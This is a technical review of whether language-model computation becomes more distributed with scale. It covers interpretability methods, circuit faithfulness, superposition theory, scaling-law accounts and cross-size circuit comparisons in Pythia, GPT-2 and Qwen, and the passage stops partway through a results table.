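# Does computation become more distributed as language models scale?

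## What "distributed" means and how it is measured

Language models are neural networks that predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all of them use the transformer design, which stacks layers of small units that work in parallel. When a transformer completes a sentence correctly, the result may depend almost entirely on a handful of these units, or thousands may each have contributed a little. Researchers call the computation localised in the first case and distributed in the second.

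The difference matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. Its most detailed results come from small models. If computation spreads over more units as models gain parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), those results may not carry over to larger models, and a unit-by-unit account of the largest ones may be infeasible. But people use "distributed" for several claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

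### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and then adds to that vector, layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream. The stream only carries information between components, which are parts of the network that one can treat as single units. Each component reads from the stream and adds its result back.

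Each layer contains attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the earlier positions to determine how much weight, or attention, each earlier position gets. It then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. The MLP layer then processes each position separately using hidden units called neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

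At the end, a matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Adapting the notation of Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, one can write

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \frac{1}{r}\Big(x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\Big[m_\ell + \sum_i h_\ell^i\Big]\Big)$$

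where $x_0$ is the starting vector, $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^i$ the output of head $i$ in that layer, and $r$ a normalising factor. With $r$ held fixed, every component makes its own additive contribution to every logit, so it makes sense to ask how many of them a prediction needs.

### Finding the components that matter

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In the example sentence, Mary and John go to the store, and the text then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". The paper measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3%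 of the time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favours this measure because contributions to it add up. Contributions to a probability don't, since the same increase in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

To test whether a head matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove its contribution. The crudest method is to set the head's output to zero, which is risky because later components may rely on its average output. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, replacing the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about who received the drink but keeps the information that a name belongs there.

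Activation patching is more targeted still. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names changed, and saves the activations. They then run it on the original prompt, replace one component's activation with the saved value, and measure how much the logit difference changes. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it shows which components the behaviour needs. Denoising patches activations from the original run into the corrupted one, and shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. The two methods can identify different components.

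A head can also influence the answer both directly, by adding to the logits, and indirectly, by changing what later components read. Lieberum and colleagues explain this with three nodes, where A feeds B both directly and through C. Overwriting A everywhere measures its total effect on B, while overwriting only the value A passes straight to B measures its direct effect. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, a head in layer 24 stood out for its total effect on multiple-choice answers, and most of that effect ran through later heads. Counting heads by direct effect alone gives such a head too little weight or misses it.

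### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They found a circuit of 26 heads, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task.

On the example sentence, the circuit works roughly as follows. At the second "John", nine early heads (three duplicate-token heads, four induction heads and two previous-token heads) produce a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence) carry this signal to the last position, where it reduces the attention that three name mover heads give to "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the output. Two negative name movers push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that this limits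 the penalty when the model is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the other eight heads when they checked for copies they had missed. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and heads that had previously contributed little wrote the right name into the output. They called these heads backup name movers.

Induction heads occur far beyond this task and are convenient to count. If a text contains "Zora Quill" and later "Zora" again, an induction head raises the logit of "Quill". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism of two heads in different layers. The earlier head writes onto each token a record of the token before it. The later one, the induction head itself, attends to the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. Olsson and colleagues saw such heads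 form early in training in models of every size they examined, provided the model had more than one layer. They argue that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. Their evidence is strong for small attention-only models, where they used ablation, and mainly correlational for large ones.

### How good is a circuit?

The usual test is faithfulness: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how closely the remainder matches the full model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as

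$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the baseline, and found that their circuit keeps 87% of the model's 3.56.

That figure depends heavily on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small variations. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100%. Ablating with activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, and some combinations gave scores below zero.

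Circuit size is just as sensitive, because it depends on how faithful a circuit must be to count. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, accept a circuit at 80% faithfulness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) requires at least 85%. It reports that the IOI circuit in a model without adversarial training needed 1,000 connections at 85%, 4,000 at 90% and 16,000 at 95%. A comparison between model sizes is worth little unless it holds the threshold and the ablation method constant.

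A circuit can also be highly faithful and still leave out parts of the model that do the same task. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. One circuit alone would score perfectly on faithfulness but contain only half the components involved. Their stricter criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the full model to keep performing similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed when the removals were random or took out a whole class, but failed when a search looked for the removals that would produce the largest gap. That gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. A 13-head circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full 26 but easier to prove incomplete. Whether GPT-2 small needs 13 heads or 26 for this task therefore depends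 on whether the explanation must still hold when heads are removed.

### Four claims in one word

"Larger models compute in a more distributed way" can mean at least four things.

"Distributed" can mean *wider participation*, where a behaviour draws on more components in a larger model than in a smaller one. The evidence for this would be that the smallest circuit meeting a fixed faithfulness threshold contains more components as the model grows, with the task, unit and ablation method also held fixed.

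"Distributed" can mean *redundancy*, where several components do the same job, so the model can lose one with little effect. In that case, ablating either of two components alone does little, but ablating both does a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, and point out that noising one component at a time finds neither of the pair, whereas denoising finds both. Whole circuits can also be redundant. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines "strong circuit non-uniqueness" as the existence of two circuits that are both faithful on the same task and share few connections.

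In a third sense of "distributed", a single component responds to several unrelated features, which makes it *polysemantic*. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Evidence of this would be a neuron that activates strongly on both legal boilerplate and baseball scores, and whose ablation harms predictions about both. The main theoretical explanation is superposition, the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

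Finally, in *self-repair*, other components change their output after an ablation in a way that offsets part of the damage. Researchers can detect this by comparing the remaining components' direct effects before and after the ablation, as Wang and colleagues did with the backup name movers. A faithfulness test cannot detect it because the test leaves the circuit in place. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a measure called kill, which is the performance lost when the circuit itself is patched. A low kill score means that components outside the circuit can perform the task, but it does not show whether they were already contributing before the patching (redundancy) or changed only in response to it (self-repair).

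None of the four claims implies another. A chain of thirty heads, each doing a different and indispensable step, has wide participation but no redundancy. A polysemantic neuron may be the only carrier of each of its features. Two duplicate heads may both run at full strength all the time, with neither changing when the other is removed, which is redundancy without self-repair. But redundancy and self-repair both make a component look unimportant when an experimenter ablates it alone, so single-component ablations undercount participation where the model has backups.

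### Counts, shares and the Pythia models

Wider participation can mean that a task uses more components or a larger share of the model's components, and these two measures can disagree. For example, a task might need 10 of the 100 components in a small model and 30 of the 1,000 in a large one. The count triples, so by that measure the computation has spread out, but the share falls from 10% to 3%, which makes it more concentrated. The count is more relevant to someone who must examine every component in the circuit, since that work triples, while the share is more relevant to someone who wants to know how much of the model could be deleted.

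Measuring either trend requires models that differ in size and little else. GPT-2 and a larger model from another laboratory would also differ in training data and design. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models built to avoid this problem. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all saw the same text in the same order, which is why so many size comparisons use them. The suite also includes 154 saved checkpoints per model, so researchers can follow a component through training.

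A circuit's share of a model's heads depends partly on how many heads the architecture has. Pythia 410M has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), while Pythia 1B has only 128 (16 layers of 8), each four times as wide. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports induction circuits of 11 heads in the 410M model and 3 in the 1B model, so the count falls by almost three quarters while the share falls only from 2.9% to 2.3%. Some of the drop in the count may come from the method, since the figure of 11 is from a screen of every head in the model. In OLMo 1B, another open model of about the same size, the induction circuit also has 3 heads, but the share is about half that of Pythia 1B because the model has 256 heads.

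### The choice of unit

The unit of counting can change the answer even more. The head numbers that Wang and colleagues list give three quite different pictures of the same IOI circuit:

| Unit | In the circuit | In GPT-2 small | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | 11 | 12 | 92% |
| Attention head | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Head at one token position | 26 | over 2,000 | 1.1% |

The task involves nearly the whole depth of the model when measured by layers, but almost none of the model when measured by heads at particular positions. All three rows leave out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs while tracing the circuit, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is ablated. The count of 26 heads also depends on a judgement call, because the backup name movers are the eight otherwise unclassified heads whose effect exceeded a 2% cut-off,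 which Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary.

At the level of neurons, how distributed a computation looks depends on how the layer is described. Arora and colleagues traced subject–verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They described the same MLP layers in two ways, by the activations of individual neurons and by the coordinates of the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream. The circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates, so the task would have looked highly distributed from the output coordinates alone. They attribute the difference to the network applying its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status, whereas the coordinates of the output vector are arbitrary. With a better method for scoring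 importance, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Many researchers doubt that neurons are the right unit, because so many appear polysemantic, and count features instead. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. On the agreement task, the neuron circuits were as small as those built from SAE features, so using features does not always give a shorter explanation.

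Units can also span multiple heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any given input. In the attention layers, a typical piece spanned several heads, and many pieces had a role that a person could name. For example, attention to the previous token is spread over several heads in that model, but a small number of these pieces account for it.

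## What theory predicts as models get wider

A wider model has more dimensions in its residual stream and more neurons in each MLP layer. Training might spread existing functions over more units or add functions that a narrower model lacks. Theories of scaling differ on which happens, and most of them describe networks far simpler than a language model.

### Dropping, separating or overlapping features

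Much of this work builds on a small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. The features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on any given input. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

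ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. Column $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the $m$-dimensional space. Training reduces the squared difference between $y$ and $x$.

The network can treat a feature in one of three ways. It can drop the feature, which causes an error every time the feature occurs. It can give the feature its own dimension, which avoids the error but uses up one of only $m$ dimensions. Or it can let the feature's direction overlap with others, which saves space but causes interference, because an active feature then also affects the outputs for the features it overlaps with.

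The best arrangement depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues studied a network with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon.

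The simplest case is two features sharing one dimension. If they point in opposite directions, then $h = x_1 - x_2$, so $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, as long as only one is active. When both are active, they partly cancel, but if each is independently active on 1% of inputs, this happens on only 0.01%. The benefit of keeping the extra feature is proportional to its frequency, while the error from both being active at once is proportional to the frequency squared. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses this argument to show that some overlap is always better than none when features are rare and independent.

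### Weak and strong superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of this network to study how the loss, or average error, falls as the width $m$ grows. The number of features stays fixed, and some features are more frequent than others.

They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With ordinary weight decay, only the most frequent features kept directions of appreciable length, a regime they call weak superposition. They also made weight decay negative, which pushes every direction towards length 1. In this regime, called strong superposition, nearly all features kept a direction, but the directions overlapped.

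Under weak superposition, the loss depends on how often the features that the network doesn't represent occur. If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, and the network represents the top $m$, with $m$ proportional to its width, the loss falls roughly as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%.

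Under strong superposition no feature is missing, and the error comes from overlaps, which geometry prevents from being arbitrarily small. Take $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, and put all their dot products into an $n \times n$ matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues sum to $n$. At most $m$ eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is smallest when each of those equals $n/m$, which gives $n^2/m$. That sum also equals the sum of all squared entries, which is $n$ from the diagonal plus the $n(n-1)$ squared overlaps. The average squared overlap is therefore at least

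$$\frac{n^2/m - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

and the largest overlap is at least the square root of this, $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the average squared overlap has a floor close to $1/m$. An active feature $j$ disturbs output $i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot w_j$, and the loss squares that disturbance. If the directions stay near the floor, the loss falls as $1/m$.

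For 50,000 features, about the size of a model's vocabulary, the average squared overlap between features is at least 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. These minimums correspond to overlaps of 0.031 and 0.022. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the minimum interference, measured as squared overlap. Ten times as many features would raise the minimum at a width of 2,000 only to 0.00050.

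Trained networks don't necessarily reach the minimum possible overlap between features. Liu and colleagues found that more frequent features came close to it, while rarer ones overlapped more. When frequencies were very uneven, rare features accounted for most of the loss, and the loss fell faster than $1/m$.

The law also holds only in networks that are wide enough. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks dropped some features, and their loss fell slowly with width. Above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, the networks kept every feature and the loss fell approximately as $1/m$. The number of features per dimension rose with width to a peak near this transition, then fell as the added dimensions separated the features. When frequencies differ, networks represent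 the rarest features last as width increases, and common features take up more dimensions.

### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues compared their prediction with four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) that have about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix $W_U$. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$. They also fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to $1/m^{\alpha_m}$ and got $\alpha_m = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1.

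This is good evidence of how models store tokens in the output matrix, but little evidence of how they compute. The toy network has no attention heads or transformer layers, and its only task is to return its input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the match does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues expect the transformer layers to add a separate loss that depends on depth. Width and depth grow together in these families, so a fit against width also partly reflects depth. The overlap between a model's token directions could also halve without changing the number of heads that solve a task such as IOI.

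Theory about depth bears more directly on participation. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss of language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. It attributes this to most layers making similar small updates, whose errors average out. Layers may form groups that share a role, and if each group grows in proportion to depth, a function would involve more layers in a deeper model but the same share of them. The paper cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same curve. It also leaves open why layers come to behave alike, which *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) investigates.

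### How many neurons one operation needs

Storing features is easier than computing new ones from them. A basic computation is the AND of two yes-or-no features, such as "the text is French" and "this is a question". One neuron can compute it, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only when both features are present. But computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons.

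*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute the ANDs of many pairs of features with shared neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has an offset of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both "French" and "question" then estimates whether both features are active. Other pairs sometimes make those neurons fire too, but the average stays close to the right answer when few features are active at once. If the input features are themselves in superposition, computing all the pairwise ANDs of $n$ features takes a width of only about $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

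In this scheme, no neuron is dedicated to a single operation, and each AND is spread over roughly $\log^4 n$ neurons. That number grows more slowly than the layer's width, so each operation uses a smaller share of the layer as the layer widens. But the result is asymptotic and is not a guide to models of realistic size. For a million features, $\log^4 n$ is about 158,000 with base-2 logarithms.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that every AND can be read off a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, as a weighted sum over all its neurons. A feature may therefore be readable from thousands of neurons in a model that doesn't use it, so how widely a feature can be read is a poor measure of how widely the model computes it.

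Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, describe a design that needs fewer neurons per operation. Each AND gets an "output channel", a random set of about $\log n$ neurons. Both input features feed every neuron in the channel, and these neurons all fire together only if both features are present. The channels overlap, which creates noise, and a further step removes it by averaging and thresholding the result. This works when each input feeds few outputs, and Adler and Shavit use other schemes for the remaining inputs. Altogether, $n$ operations take about $\sqrt{n}\,\log n$ neurons.

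They also proved that one cannot do much better. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of $n$ ANDs, and its parameters determine which list it computes. There are at least $n!$ orderings, so specifying one takes about $n \log n$ bits. A layer of $m$ neurons has about $m^2$ weights, so with fixed depth and precision it can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ features, even though it could store exponentially many. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to an architecture that must handle all of these lists, and that a network for one particular function can be smaller.

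These results suggest that if a network filled its capacity as it widened, doubling its width would roughly quadruple the number of operations, which adds only a constant to $\log n$. Each operation would use slightly more neurons than before, but these would make up little more than half the previous share of the layer. Each neuron would contribute to almost twice as many operations. So polysemanticity could increase steeply with width while participation hardly changed.

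Whether training finds such solutions depends partly on the loss function. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found output channels in small networks after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Changing the training objective alone can therefore switch a network from dedicated neurons to shared ones, but the experiment used a single 50-neuron layer, so it doesn't show how this changes with width.

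### New skills or bigger old ones

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives one possible account of what a larger language model learns that a smaller one doesn't. It proposes that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, such as the ability to continue a numbered sequence. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

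Suppose the $k$-th most used quantum helps on a fraction of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\beta+1)}$. A model that has learned the first $K$ quanta then has a loss, above its minimum, proportional to $K^{-\beta}$. If every quantum takes $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ of them, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. Doubling the model doubles the number of quanta, but the new ones are rarely used, so they help little on average. For the first six Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 6%.

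On this view, a skill that smaller models already have still takes $C$ parameters in a larger model, so its share of the parameters halves each time the model doubles in size. This follows from assuming that a skill takes a fixed number of parameters, which Michaud and colleagues did for simplicity. They did test the order of learning, by training networks of 10 to 500 neurons on 500 small puzzles that appeared with different frequencies. Wider networks solved more puzzles, roughly from the most common to the rarest, and each puzzle had an approximate network size below which networks failed to solve it.

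The results were less tidy on real text. Across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the latter polygenic, because several quanta seem to contribute to the prediction. If they are right, a prediction can draw on more components in a larger model even though no individual skill has spread. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they allow that scaling might change what networks learn altogether.

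Later work has adjusted the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds the amount of unique text as a limit on the number of quanta, alongside the number of parameters. This matters for suites like Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same text, because extra parameters add no new quanta once data is the limit. The theory does not specify what those parameters do instead.

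Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* that the extra parameters go to skills that smaller models already have. In their toy problems, each subtask used more neurons as the network grew, but the same share of the total, and the loss on a subtask was inversely proportional to its number of neurons. They used these results to reproduce the scaling law of the Chinchilla models. Since both accounts predict a power law, scaling curves can't show which is right. The accounts disagree about where the added capacity goes, so testing them requires looking inside models of different sizes.

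### Do skills have their own neurons?

Even a skill that needs a fixed number of parameters need not occupy an identifiable set of neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on two families of puzzles. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to the first family, and accuracy on it fell quickly. It recovered after 1,000 more training steps, which is too few to learn the task from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. But the network could often recover some ability on the second family as well, because the two were entangled in the same neurons. How entangled they were varied a lot with the random starting weights.

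The task did not require this entanglement, but nothing in ordinary training favours a tidier layout. When the researchers trained the network further on the first family, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, they could remove more neurons without harming that family, and the network permanently lost the second family.

The same paper also tried to prune a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, down to a model of Python code. After some retraining, removing components at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest estimated importance, so the importance scores did not identify a separate set of Python neurons. This is weaker evidence about single skills, because writing Python draws on many skills and retraining can rebuild what pruning removed. The result shows that a broad ability can be spread out, but it covers only one size of language model, so it does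 not show whether the spread grows with scale.

### Predictions for count, share and overlap

| Theory | Count per function | Share per function | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong superposition (Liu and colleagues) | No prediction | No prediction | Squared overlap between features falls as $1/m$ |
| Output channels (Adler and Shavit) | Neurons per operation grow as $\log n$ | Falls | Operations per neuron rise if the network fills its capacity |
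| Quantization model (Michaud and colleagues) | Parameters per skill stay constant | Falls | No prediction |
| Resource model (Song and colleagues) | Neurons per subtask rise in step with the network | Constant | No prediction |
| Similar layers (*Inverse Depth Scaling*) | Layers per function rise with depth | Constant | No prediction |

The two entries under overlap don't conflict, because one concerns pairs of feature directions and the other concerns neurons. A wider model could have less overlap between any two feature directions and also have more polysemantic neurons.

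None of these theories predicts that a function will take up a growing share of the model. The resource model and the similar-layers account predict that the number of parts a function uses will grow, but only if the extra capacity goes to functions the model already has. If it goes mainly to rarer skills, as in the quantization model, the existing functions need not spread. None of the theories on its own gives a reason to expect every function to become more spread out with scale.

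## The same task's circuit compared across model sizes

The most direct way to test the theories of scaling is to choose one task, use the same method to find its circuit in models of several sizes, and count the components in each circuit.

### The same algorithm at different sizes

Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across model sizes for four tasks that are easy enough for small Pythia models. One was indirect object identification (IOI). In the greater-than task, the model is given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The other two tasks test subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are") and gendered pronouns (a sentence about Paul should continue with "he").

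Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the 6.9B and 12B models because of the compute required. Tracing a circuit exactly means patching the model's connections one by one, which takes more runs as the model grows, so they used an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). An edge is a connection from one component (an attention head or MLP layer) to a later one. EAP-IG runs the model a fixed number of times, whatever its size, and uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge's value were replaced with its value from a corrupted prompt. The edges with the largest estimated effects enter the circuit first, and a binary search finds the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance.

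For IOI, they also checked whether models of different sizes use the same algorithm. Pythia 160M uses much the same steps as GPT-2 small, except that copy-suppression heads help by lowering the score of the wrong name. To measure how much each step matters, they ablated the heads responsible for it and divided the effect by that of ablating every head that could have influenced the next step. In models from 160M to 2.8B, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The circuits differed in some ways. For example, the larger models use duplicate-token heads for this task, while Pythia 160M does not.

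A larger model therefore seems to solve IOI in roughly the same way as a smaller one. But each of these scores pools all the heads of one type, so it would look the same whether one head or ten carried out a step.

### Larger circuits, by an unknown amount

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tended to have larger circuits on four tasks. They counted the attention heads and MLP layers in each circuit, averaged the count over the training checkpoints, and correlated it with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns.

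A correlation doesn't measure how fast circuits grow with model size. It can be the same whether they grow from 20 components to 25 or from 20 to 200. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only the one for the greater-than task does. The averages also include checkpoints from early in training, before a model can do the task, when Tigges and colleagues say its circuits are generally not meaningful.

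The correlations also don't show whether circuits take up a larger share of bigger models. Pythia 70M has 54 attention heads and MLP layers in total and Pythia 1.4B has 408, so a circuit could have seven times as many components in the larger model and still make up a smaller share of it.

Circuit size can also change as a single model trains. It fluctuated a lot on some tasks and stayed stable on others, with no clear pattern by task or model. The set of components in the circuit tended to be more stable in larger models. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but performance on the task did not drop.

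Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Tigges and colleagues see this as support for the quantization model, in which models learn skills in order of how often they are useful. But evidence about when models learn a skill doesn't test the quantization model's separate prediction that each skill takes a fixed number of parameters.

### A "concentration ratio" that falls

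In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) test models on working out who did what in a sentence. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model has to mark "the dog", which is the agent of the sentence. They set the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer to zero, one at a time, and measured the effect on questions about agents. They report how many of these components it takes to account for 80% of the total effect, as both a count and a share.

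| Model | All components | Components for 80% of the effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom, 0.4M | 4 | 2.3 | 58% |
| Custom, 3.2M | 8 | 4.7 | 58% |
| Custom, 18.9M | 12 | 6.3 | 53% |
| Custom, 57M | 16 | 7.3 | 46% |
| GPT-2 small, 124M | 24 | 11.3 | 47% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355M | 48 | 21.3 | 44% |

The last column, which Griffiths and Musolesi call the "concentration ratio", is the number of components needed for 80% of the effect divided by the total number of components. They take its fall as a sign that computation becomes more distributed, but a lower ratio means that a smaller share of the components accounts for that effect. If every component mattered equally, the ratio would be 80%, and the larger models are further from that than the smaller ones. The number of components needed does support their reading, since it rises about ninefold, although the total rises twelvefold.

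The components here are whole layers, so the table cannot show whether computation spreads over more heads or neurons within a layer. It also combines two sets of models. Griffiths and Musolesi trained the first four on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, while GPT-2 was trained on a much larger collection of web pages. The fairest comparison is between the two GPT-2 models, where the number of layers doubles, the count nearly doubles and the share barely changes. This is close to what the similar-layers account of scaling predicts.

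They also ablated neurons that respond selectively to one role. Ablating the agent neurons lowered the score on agent questions by 9.4 percentage points in GPT-2 small but by only 0.8 in GPT-2 medium. In Pythia, the loss was 8.3 points at 70M, 1.5 at 160M and zero at 410M. This could mean that larger models spread the role over more neurons, but the method selects at most 20 neurons per layer, and Pythia 410M has twice as many neurons in each layer as Pythia 70M, so the same ablation removes a smaller share of the layer. Neurons selective for time expressions ("yesterday", "during the meeting") showed the opposite pattern in GPT-2, where ablating them caused a loss of 0.5 points in the small model and 3.9 in the medium one.

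### Grouped-query attention

The models discussed so far all use the same kind of attention. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the kind of attention has a larger effect than the number of parameters on how concentrated a circuit is.

In standard multi-head attention, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, each head computes its own queries and keys, along with its own values, which are the information it copies. While generating text, a model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this cost by making several query heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = h/n_{kv}$ query heads, and query head $i$ computes

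$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor$$

where $d$ is the dimension of a head and $g$ is the number of the group. Heads in a group can still attend to different positions, because their queries differ, but they all copy from the same values. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, each layer has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so seven query heads share each set.

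Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on IOI, on induction with random repeated tokens, and on recall of facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table gives the number of heads this took. "Own facts" are those that model knows, and "shared facts" are those all three models in its family know.

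| Model | Query heads in model | IOI | Induction | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | no ability | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
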